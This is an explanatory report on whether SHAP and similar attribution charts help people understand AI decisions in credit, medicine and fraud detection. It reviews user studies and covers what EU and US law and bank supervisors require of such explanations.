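| Knowing its limits | Ask whether the chart shows that a larger balance would raise her score. |
| Deciding better with it | Compare her next decision with those of applicants who got no chart. |

Alice might find her chart clear and correctly see that her balance has the longest bar, but still wrongly take it to mean that saving more would get her the loan.

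Liking is the easiest of the four to measure, because it takes only a questionnaire. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), for example, five clinicians rated SHAP charts favourably, though the paper warns against treating this as evidence of clinical benefit. Many developers don't ask anyone's opinion of their explanations. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cite a review of 213 studies of AI in cardiology, in which almost half the studies didn't evaluate their explanations and only 11% used feedback from health professionals.

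*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that a survey of user studies found often inconsistent results across trust, usability, understanding and performance, as one would expect if these are separate things.

### A credit chart and its readers

An experiment on laypeople comes close to Alice's situation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a neural network to give applications for a higher credit limit a score from 0 to 100. It used six inputs, such as the applicant's number of loans and the percentage of payments made on time. Applicants needed a score of 50.

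The researchers recruited 320 people online and excluded four who failed attention checks. Most of the remaining 316 knew little about AI. Half saw SHAP charts, and the other half saw curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one input changed and the rest stayed the same. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones, including Alex, whom the system had refused with a score of 31.

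A SHAP chart contains the answers to four of the ten questions, which were of two kinds:

- Which two factors had the biggest impact on Alex's score?
- Did his current on-time payment rate count for or against him?

It doesn't contain the answers to the other six, which were of three kinds:

- If his number of loans went up and nothing else changed, would his score be higher or lower?
- What could he change to get a score of 50?
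- Is on-time payment rate the most important factor for all applicants?

Every question offered the option "Cannot tell from this explanation", which was the correct answer for the last three kinds. The question about the number of loans is among them because, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, an input can have the same SHAP value in two models that respond in opposite ways when it changes.

One group saw the SHAP charts with only a short note on what they showed. Two other groups could also question a chatbot during the practice stage, but not during the test. One chatbot explained why the chart couldn't answer certain questions. The other did the same and then gave a second explanation that could answer them.

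| Help with the SHAP chart | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits and added another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Readers with only the note could usually read the chart but rarely noticed when it couldn't answer a question. Judging by the answer options in the published examples, random guessing would have recognised about 28% of the unanswerable questions, almost exactly the share these readers recognised.

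They probably weren't guessing, though. Before the experiment, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people about the same kinds of charts. All nine correctly identified the most important inputs and whether each had counted for or against the applicant. But four of them also thought the bars showed what would happen if an input changed. One pointed to three inputs that had counted against the applicant and reasoned, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". The same reasoning about another input, the percentage of available credit already used, could lead an applicant to borrow more to look creditworthy.

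Xuan and colleagues would mark an answer wrong if the chart doesn't support it, even if it is true of the model. For example, most people know that paying on time helps a credit score, and a reader who answers from that knowledge may well be right about the model. The 28.7% therefore shows that readers misjudge what a chart can establish, but their beliefs about the model may be wrong less than 71.3% of the time. This distinction matters less for an input like number of loans, where common sense doesn't settle whether a higher number raises or lowers the score.

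The chatbots may also have helped somewhat less than the results suggest, because people in those groups spent about six minutes longer on the study and were told to find out what the chart could and couldn't provide, which was close to a description of the test. However, they also did better on the questions that the chart could answer, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "Cannot tell" to everything.

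More charts without further comment probably wouldn't help Alice much. The nine interviewees later saw three kinds of explanation side by side, which together contained all the answers. They tended to stick with their favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. A simpler chatbot supplied the right explanation but didn't point out the original mistake, and the mistake often remained.

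The other half of the experiment shows that people can misread one of the better alternatives to a SHAP chart. If Alice's bank sent her its scores for a series of larger balances, they would form a curve like the ones in the experiment. Readers given such curves with only a short note recognised 16.4% of the questions the curves couldn't answer. A common mistake was to assume that the steepest curve showed the most important input, as all nine interviewees had done. With the fuller chatbot, recognition rose to 60.6%.

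### Easy charts and overconfident readers

People who learned a chart's limits from a chatbot understood it much better than people who had only the note, but they didn't find it significantly easier to understand. Those who learned the limits without getting a second explanation rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than the other groups did. They had seen the same kind of chart but were more aware of what was missing. An organisation that chose the explanation its customers rated as more detailed could therefore end up with the one that left them more mistaken.

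*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from an earlier experiment, which tested 200 people on four types of explanation: a diagram of the model's structure, a map of its decisions, a counterfactual and a list of important inputs. People understood the map and the list best, but were also most likely to draw conclusions from them that they didn't support. Those who did so tended to be overconfident, while people who recognised the explanations' limits were less confident.

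These explanations came from logistic regressions and decision trees, which are directly readable, so the misreadings can't have come from a post-hoc method that described the model badly. Replacing an opaque model with a scorecard would remove doubts about whether the explanation is true, but Alice could still misread it. Similarly, in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people who could see a simple pricing formula were worse at correcting its mistakes than people who couldn't.

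### What clinicians prefer

Doctors and nurses have more training than most bank customers, and more reason to question a prediction. Studies generally find that they like attributions. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians from two American health systems looked at five realistic but artificial patients, all of whom a neural network had put at high risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. The clinicians saw three explanations of each prediction: an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, the risk is high". The attributions came from integrated gradients rather than SHAP, but they have a similar form.

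After each explanation, the clinicians rated several statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement):

| Average agreement that the explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Was itself understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Attributions had the highest average rating on every statement, but all the averages were below 1, the score for "agree somewhat". When the clinicians rated each type of explanation in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

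Nobody tested whether the clinicians read the attributions correctly, and the attributions weren't simple. A value of 4.5 for a patient's oxygen supply meant that this measurement raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average measurement did. A clinician could easily agree that a chart of these values was understandable without being able to explain the number. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that people's ratings of their own understanding may not match their results on objective tests.

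They also asked the clinicians to rank the five measurements that best indicated a patient's risk, and let them revise the ranking after each explanation. Attributions caused the most revisions, an average of 0.81 per viewing. Brown and colleagues see this as a way for explanations to improve decisions, by offering a second opinion. That may be right if the model has learned something the clinician missed. But an attribution describes what moved the model's output, and the model may rely on the wrong things. Every patient in the study was meant to look high-risk, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have helped clinicians catch a false alarm.

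Haas, Högemann and Thomas interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a planned warning system for heart failure. Each saw a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals and a rule, all for one patient. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, mostly because the coloured bars gave a quick overview.

Seven of the 15 were nevertheless unclear about what the values meant. "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is," one cardiologist said. A short explanation resolved most of the confusion about labels and units. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* similarly found in 2022 that clinicians didn't understand SHAP values well enough without additional spoken explanation.

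Other misunderstandings may be harder to notice. Twelve of the 15 thought the SHAP chart would help them act on the prediction. One cardiologist would have used it when deciding on medication doses and whether to investigate anaemia. Investigating seems sensible, since the chart points to an abnormal result that a doctor can check. Adjusting a dose is riskier, because the chart doesn't show that changing the blood value would lower the predicted risk, let alone help the patient. The interviewees spotted this danger in the counterfactuals, which stated the changes explicitly. One warned that a table in which more haemoglobin lowered the risk might prompt an inappropriate transfusion.

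Ten interviewees also said that the SHAP chart agreed with their clinical judgement. This agreement is some reassurance about the model but a poor test of an explanation, since a plausible chart can be wrong. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, examined what happens when explanations conflict. They showed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses correct warnings about two patients, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top of its list, while the second left it out.

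The disagreement didn't trouble most of the clinicians as long as the warning was right, and they would examine the patient anyway. They trusted explanations more when the explanations matched their own view of the case, much as some data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' survey chose between conflicting explanations by intuition.

This is a reasonable way to treat a warning, but it means the explanation adds little. A few of the clinicians did say that an unexpected but plausible explanation would make them think again, and an attribution could be most useful in such cases.

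### Whether clinicians decide better

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes a trial that measured behaviour as well as opinions. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians decided on orders for blood products before surgery, saw a system's advice, and could then change their decisions. They saw some advice on its own, some with a SHAP chart, and some with a SHAP chart and an interpretation in clinical terms.

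The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. For example, if a doctor would have ordered two units of blood but settles on three after seeing advice to order four, the doctor has moved halfway. On average, senior doctors moved 34% of the way when they saw only the advice, 57% when they also saw SHAP, and 73% when they saw SHAP and the clinical interpretation. For doctors in training, the figures were 51%, 59% and 73%. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings also rose with each addition.

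Doctors were more likely to accept the advice when the SHAP chart came with a clinical interpretation than when they saw the chart alone. The trial didn't test whether the interpretation would work as well without the chart. Greater acceptance improves decisions only when the advice is better than the doctor's first choice, and can otherwise make them worse.

In Orlowska's thesis, clinicians decided whether to admit or discharge COVID-19 patients, with advice explained by SHAP or by a small decision tree. They rated SHAP more comprehensible and helpful than the tree, and followed the advice 86% of the time. But the system classified only 50% of the cases correctly. If both figures cover the same cases, the clinicians must have followed wrong advice in at least 36% of them. Orlowska suggests that they may have relied on the advice too much. But they might have followed it just as often without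 explanations.

People's stated trust also does not reliably predict what they do. In a 2023 study of intensive-care admissions, *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, physicians moved 34% of the way towards a computer's advice, although they rated their trust in it at a median of only 4 out of 10.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked when they received safe or unsafe treatment advice. The physicians looked more at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but they didn't look more at the explanations beside it. How much they looked at an explanation also had no clear relationship with how useful they said it was. This casts some doubt on the idea that explanations help doctors reject bad advice, since a doctor can't spot a flaw in an explanation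 without looking at it.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas describe a study in which radiologists made more accurate diagnoses when they had heatmaps showing which parts of a scan had influenced the model, but were also less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a newer study in *Nature Medicine*, in which explanations sometimes made the decisions of doctors and laypeople worse. Both studies used images, so they are only indirect evidence about SHAP charts of blood tests or bank balances.

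### Nurses and their shifts

The people affected by a system's decisions seldom see its SHAP values, but a hospital in Taiwan is an exception. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) followed 156 nurses there for six months under manual scheduling and six months under a new AI system. A random forest predicted how much work each nurse could take on, and the nurses could look up SHAP explanations of these predictions. All of them had an hour of training in the system and in reading SHAP values.

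Eighty-two nurses (52.6%) looked at the explanations regularly. In a survey, 78.2% said SHAP helped them understand their shifts, 71.2% said it increased their trust, and 64.1% said it showed them ways to improve their position in the schedule. Managers reported fewer complaints, and one said that when a nurse questioned an assignment, "I can show them the SHAP explanation."

The 78.2% who said the explanations helped them amounts to 122 nurses, so at least 40 of them weren't regular users. Nurses who looked at explanations more often were also more satisfied, but Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. They didn't test whether anybody interpreted the SHAP values correctly, and they call this an unmeasured "comprehension gap".

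The SHAP explanations also did not address the nurses' question, because they covered the predicted workload, while a separate program assigned the shifts. That program had to cover every ward, respect rest periods, accommodate requests and spread unpopular shifts evenly. A nurse might have got Saturday night because two colleagues had asked for it off. Her SHAP chart would show her fatigue score, experience and recent overtime, and it could be accurate without including her colleagues' requests.

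If the nurse accepted the chart as the reason for her schedule, the manager would have one fewer complaint, but the nurse would understand her schedule less well than before. This may not have happened often. Complaints may have fallen mainly because the new schedules were much fairer. The least experienced nurses made up 26.9% of the staff, and their share of night shifts fell from 42.1% to 27.4%.

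### Data scientists and fraud analysts

Specialists misread attributions too. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use two explanation tools, SHAP and an explainable boosting machine, and surveyed another 197. Many participants trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Xuan and colleagues cite this study and a later one, in which practitioners' expectations of attributions didn't consistently match the assumptions behind the methods. Data scientists have probably become more familiar with SHAP since 2020, but someone can be familiar with its charts without knowing how the software fills in an absent input.

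*How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021) directly tested how explanations affected fraud analysts' decisions on real transactions. The analysts worked in three stages, first with only the transaction data, then with a model's score added, and finally with an explanation of the score from LIME, SHAP or a third method. They were most accurate, but slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding an explanation recovered some of the lost accuracy.

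The analysts therefore did better with explanations than with a bare score, but better still without the model. This would have given a company that had already decided to show its analysts a score a reason to add explanations, and a company that was still deciding a reason to consider whether the time saved was worth the extra mistakes.

Even the improvement over a bare score may not hold in general. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe and colleagues made the experiment more like the analysts' real work and found no evidence that the explanations added anything. Fraud analysts are about the most favourable group to test, since they know the data and see many cases. Alice will see one chart about one decision and get no feedback on whether she read it correctly.

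### Attributions rewritten as prose

Many people find sentences easier to understand than charts. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) built software that sends SHAP values and charts to a GPT model and returns an explanation in ordinary language. The developer can name and describe the inputs, choose the language, and specify a general or expert reader. Each explanation took about 15 seconds and cost under two cents.

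The researchers tested adding text to the charts for a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. People who saw both found the explanations easier to understand than charts alone, though the researchers call their findings preliminary. Some of this improvement is surely real, because a patient can't do much with a bar labelled "AST" but learns something from being told that AST is an enzyme found in the liver and muscles.

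But the study measured whether people felt they understood, and people tend to prefer text whatever it contains. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Occlusion-1 at first seemed to score higher on trust and on how well people felt they understood. Once the analysis accounted for format, the only clear result was that Occlusion-1 written as text scored higher than SHAP drawn as a chart, so people seem to have been responding largely to the text rather than the method.

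Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes confused two numbers on a SHAP chart, the model's average output and its prediction for the case. In Alice's chart, these are 0.70 and 0.41. A text that confused them would give her score as 0.70, well above the cut-off of 0.50, and leave her wondering why the bank had refused her. The researchers now define both numbers in their instructions to the model. At OCBC, fraud analysts preferred written summaries to charts, but language models sometimes exaggerated the SHAP values.

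An auditor could catch such errors by comparing the text with the numbers, but additions are harder to catch. The liver explanation stated that high AST levels might indicate liver damage. This is good medical information, but the SHAP values show only how much AST moved the model's output. Similarly, a letter to Alice might say that her low balance counted against her because it suggested she would struggle with repayments. The language model would have supplied that reason from general knowledge about lending, but Alice could mistake it for the bank's reasoning because she couldn't tell which half of the sentence came from the credit model.

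Finding a text convincing differs from understanding the model, mainly because a fluent writer can make almost any list of inputs sound sensible. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP values, and 11 agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction. A test of whether that trust was justified would also have included reports written from deliberately scrambled SHAP values. If 11 of the 12 had trusted those as well, a convincing report would be no evidence that the attributions behind it were right.

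Language models can do better than this, as the chatbots in Xuan and colleagues' experiment show. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1, but ordinary software calculated the SHAP values and drew the charts. The researchers also gave the model a written account of what each kind of explanation can and can't establish. It still made mistakes, choosing the right tool for 83 of 100 sampled questions. But people who had used the chatbots did better afterwards, without the chatbots' help, on questions with right and wrong answers.

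Alice's bank could apply the same approach to a letter, with these invented figures:

> Compared with the average applicant, your account balance lowered your score the most. This comparison does not show what would happen if you saved more, so we tested that separately. With a balance of $9,000 and no other changes, you would have scored 0.51, just above the cut-off.

Before using the letter, the bank could send it to a few dozen past applicants and ask them questions about what it does and doesn't establish. They might well prefer a smoother letter that said only that her balance was the main problem, so the bank should choose between the two by how many questions people answer correctly.

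## What laws and regulators require an explanation to do

None of the main European or American laws on explaining credit decisions mentions SHAP or LIME. Each requires one party to give another certain information, but doesn't specify how to obtain it. Alice's chart might therefore satisfy one duty but not another.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in the European Union to see the personal data that organisations hold about them. When a computer alone makes a decision with serious effects, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this right included an explanation of the individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

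The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and rated her a poor risk. The agency later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, and the court that had to enforce the ruling asked the Court of Justice what an adequate explanation would contain.

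The Court answered that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, briefly and in plain language. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a merely plausible explanation of the model isn't enough. The agency can't use its model's complexity as an excuse. It also can't just send her the formula or describe every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible. She has to understand the reasons well enough to give her own view of the decision and contest it.

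A SHAP chart is certainly concise. If it shows every input, it can also help with another of the Court's requirements, that the customer be able to tell which of her data the agency used. (A chart made with conditional draws might give credit to data that the model ignored.)

The chart does worse on the one type of explanation the Court offered as an example. The judges wrote that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values can't reliably give even the direction of such a change. Alice's bank would be following the Court's example if it told her that a balance of $9,000 would have brought her score to 0.51, but it would have to rerun the model to get that figure.

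The Court didn't say that a counterfactual was the only acceptable form of explanation, so a national judge might accept a well-explained chart. Still, a bank that sends only the chart is taking an unnecessary risk, because it could produce the counterfactual with a few runs of the model.

Alice's most basic question is whether the bank had her balance right. A different part of Article 15 covers this by giving her the right to see the data itself. A chart that shows a bar for her balance but not the recorded figure doesn't satisfy that right.

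The customer in the Austrian case also wanted to check that the agency's explanation was true. A court-appointed expert had recommended giving her the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over twelve months. The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't require all of this. But if a company withholds information as a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice also found Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets incompatible with the GDPR. An outsider can therefore check the explanation the company chose, which Alice can't do by herself, but only once there is a dispute.

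The right in Article 15(1)(h) does not cover every decision in which a person takes part. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If a loan officer gives the score only modest weight, the decision could still fall outside the rule.

### The consumer credit directive

The EU's new consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, partly closes this gap. It covers any assessment of a borrower that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to express a view, and a review of the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. A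 lender that refuses an application must also tell the applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

An attribution could help the employee who has to explain the assessment to Alice, because the chart shows that Alice's balance had the largest negative bar. But the chart doesn't include the cut-off, which Alice needs to understand the effect of her score, or anything about the system's risks, such as how often it refuses people who would have repaid. The chart also doesn't replace a human review of the decision. An employee who only reads the bars aloud and confirms the refusal has barely reviewed it.

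### The AI Act

The AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, along with many uses in areas such as employment and education. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three layers of duties to explain such systems. The provider is the company that develops the system, and Alice's bank is the deployer, though a bank that builds its own model is both.

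| Provision | Who owes the duty | Main recipient | What they must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 | Provider | Authorities and assessors | Documentation of the system's design, logic, parameters and performance |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Provider | Deployer and its staff | Instructions on the system's abilities, limits and outputs, and the means to oversee it |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

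The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. As passed, it applied these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing Articles 11, 13 and 14 for credit-scoring systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal didn't name Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the proposal would also postpone the rules that define them.

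A provider could include SHAP values averaged over many applicants, with the baseline and settings, in the documentation required by Article 11. These values would describe some of the model's behaviour, but not why the developers chose its inputs or how well it performs. The Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, so an independent expert may not check the documentation before the system goes into use.

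Attributions fit best under Articles 13 and 14, which are meant to help the bank's staff interpret the system's output and overrule it when necessary. Article 14 refers to interpretation tools, but it also requires that staff be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system. In the trial of blood orders before surgery, doctors followed the system's advice more closely when they saw a SHAP chart. A provider that adds such charts should therefore test whether staff still reject bad recommendations.

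In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) applied the Act to a system that predicts how long patients will stay in a crowded intensive care unit, so that coordinators can decide whom to move when new patients need beds. The researchers, who include legal experts and engineers, think explanations can help with transparency and oversight, but they found that explanation methods can't meet all the Act's obligations. Providers also need risk management, technical standards and legal assessments. Hummel and colleagues add that the Act mostly regulates providers and deployers, although in a hospital the clinician is responsible for the decision.

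Article 86 of the Act lets Alice ask the bank for an explanation. Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, it applies even when the system only informs a human decision. The bank would have to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. A faithful chart could be a reasonable start on the main elements. To understand the system's role, Alice needs to know whether a score below 0.50 meant automatic refusal, whether an employee could have overruled it, and whether anyone considered doing so. None of this is in the model, so no attribution method can find it. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights like this one are misleading because legal and machine reasoning are too different. Whether a legal explanation has to justify a decision is a question about accountability.

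The standard also varies outside data protection and AI law. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements from several areas of European and German law, including product liability and company directors' duty to check that advice they rely on is plausible. It concludes that each area requires explanations with different properties, and that existing methods don't fully meet any of these requirements. The main weaknesses are the correctness of the explanations and the lack of estimates of how confident one can be in them.

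### Scoring SHAP and LIME against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to measure how well explanation methods suit the AI Act. They rated ten methods on seven properties, from 1 (not exhibited) to 5 (fully exhibited). ChatGPT suggested the first ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature.

SHAP, when computed exactly, scored 5 both for including only inputs that influence the output and for not missing any. It scored 4 for stability and resistance to manipulation, and 3 for completeness, brevity and level of detail. LIME scored no higher than 3 on any criterion, and it received the lowest possible rating for both stability and resistance to manipulation.

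A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each provision requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The method's score is the average of its results for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, leaving out any group that the provision doesn't mention. For SHAP under Article 86, the calculation is:

- Faithfulness: (5/5 + 5/5) / 2 = 1.00
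- Robustness: (1 × 4/5 + 0.5 × 4/5) / 1.5 = 0.80
- Complexity, which here means only brevity: 3/5 = 0.60
- Overall: (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80

SHAP came first for all three groups of duties. Sovrano and colleagues list only the three best methods for each, but LIME's scores follow from their ratings and formula:

| Provision | SHAP | Runner-up | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | 0.80 | 0.68 (Anchors, which produces short if-then rules) | 0.40 |
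| Articles 13 and 14 | 0.84 | 0.70 (RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to choose rules) | 0.30 |
| Article 11 | 0.76 | 0.73 (RuleSHAP) | Excluded |

The exclusion is because LIME explains individual predictions after the fact, while Article 11 calls for a general description in advance.

Sovrano and colleagues say explicitly that the scores don't prove compliance, though a vendor could easily turn the first row into a claim that SHAP is "80% compliant". The scores are meant to help a developer choose a promising method. They are judgements, meaningful only in comparison with the other methods on the list, and they assume that the method is implemented carefully and that the organisation has proper data governance, human oversight and documentation.

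Even for that purpose, the scores need some care. Averaging lets high ratings on other properties offset a failure on a mandatory one. Anchors ranks second under Article 86 even though stability is mandatory there and Anchors has the lowest possible rating for it. A court wouldn't excuse an unreliable explanation because it was short. Dividing the ratings by five also means a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.20.

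SHAP's two perfect ratings are the most doubtful part of the scoring. Létoffé and colleagues showed that SHAP can assign zero importance to an input that matters and nonzero importance to one that doesn't. If SHAP were rated 3 instead of 5 on both properties, its Article 86 score would fall to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors. The rankings held up in the scoring study's sensitivity test, but the test varied only the legal weights, not the ratings.

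They also left out how an organisation presents an explanation, reasoning that laws usually specify content and a reasonable level of clarity. But Alice needs that clarity under Article 86, and the experiments on credit charts suggest that a SHAP chart on its own often misleads people about what would change their score.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or explain how to get them. The lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

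Attributions fit the duty under Regulation B better than they fit the European duties, because Regulation B calls for a short list of factors. According to its official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But the lender must give the real reasons and can't leave out a principal one, even if it would look odd.

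Suppose Alice's bank is American and wants to turn her chart into a notice. It drops the bar for time in her job, which helped her. It ranks the other three, decides that age is too small to count as a principal reason, and puts the remaining two into words:

> We are unable to approve your application. The principal reasons are: insufficient account balance; insufficient income.

Alice can read this in a few seconds, which is an advantage over the chart. But she no longer sees that balance had, by SHAP's measure, two and a half times the effect of income, or that she was compared with the average applicant. She also doesn't learn that she missed the cut-off by 0.09, which might have encouraged her to try again.

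The word "insufficient" in the notice also suggests that more money in the account would have helped, which the SHAP value doesn't establish. The bank would need to rerun the model with larger balances before using that word.

The omission of age matters for a different reason. American law lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, but not count it against an applicant who is 62 or older. If Alice is 65, the negative SHAP value for age, which the notice leaves out, is a sign that the bank may be breaking the law. It isn't proof, because a SHAP value can be negative even when the model doesn't treat older people worse. But it would give an examiner good reason to test the model.

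Regulation B's commentary also allows the bank to choose a baseline, although it doesn't use that word. For a scoring system, the lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Or it may compare her with applicants who scored at or just above the minimum needed to pass. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. In Alice's case, the two comparisons might look like this, with invented figures in the second row:

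| Compared with | Balance | Income | Age | Time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (0.70) | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.04 | +0.03 | −0.29 |
| Applicants who barely passed (0.51) | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.10 |

People who barely pass often have small balances too, so Alice's balance explains less of the difference between her and them. If the bank gave only one reason, it would be her balance under the first comparison and her income under the second. The second comparison would probably be more useful to Alice, as it would be to Ben, but a lender may use either.

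For a time, federal guidance directly addressed post-hoc explanations, which are produced after a model is trained. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders couldn't use an algorithm if its complexity kept them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau noted that post-hoc methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form if that reason didn't reflect what the model had used.

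The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act and Regulation B didn't change, so lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons. But the withdrawal removed the bureau's statement that a lender relying on a method like SHAP must check its output against the model. A careful lender would do that anyway, since unchecked output could lead it to send false reasons to thousands of applicants.

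In 2024, Colorado passed an act that would give people more than a list of reasons for important decisions made with AI, including decisions about loans. A person who received an unfavourable decision would get the principal reasons, an account of how the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. They could also correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. After delays, the state's rules are due to take effect in January 2027. An attribution could help identify the principal reasons, but the other requirements depend on the bank's records and staff.

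### What bank supervisors look for

Supervisors mainly care whether a bank manages its risks, so they ask for different evidence. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. In a spring 2026 report, it named "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

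Recent US guidance has mostly become less prescriptive. In April 2026 the OCC (2026) and two other federal agencies replaced their guidance on managing model risk and withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports.

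On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners titled with the federal government's current term for AI. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework lets examiners adjust their scrutiny to what could go wrong, how much authority the system has, and how closely people supervise it, but sets no new requirements for banks. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) explains that a simple AI agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that a bank uses only internally. Schroeder adds that banks typically follow such guidance closely even though it isn't binding.

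That is a sensible way to rank risks, and it doesn't treat a model as dangerous just because it is complicated. But Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, complains that the framework ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. Its AI director, Evan LeFlore, asked "how can a bank claim its processes are credible?" if it can't explain a refusal. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every unfavourable credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

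The first demand largely repeats existing law, since Regulation B already applies to lenders that use AI, and the OCC says it expects banks to obey the applicable laws. The second would add more, because an applicant can see whether a notice contains reasons, but only someone with access to the model can check whether they are true. There has been less federal guidance on how lenders should verify the reasons since the bureau withdrew its circulars.

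International supervisors discuss SHAP and LIME by name, as in the insurance supervisors' guidance. In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that the methods can be inaccurate or unstable, that their results may not generalise from one case to others, and that there is not yet an accepted measure of whether an explanation is good enough. A supervisor therefore has no agreed standard for accepting a SHAP chart as proof that a model is explainable.

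Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could let banks use models that can't be fully explained, provided the models perform better and the banks manage the risks. For models that determine how much capital a bank holds, they propose safeguards such as restricting the model to certain types of exposure or setting a minimum for the capital figure it produces.

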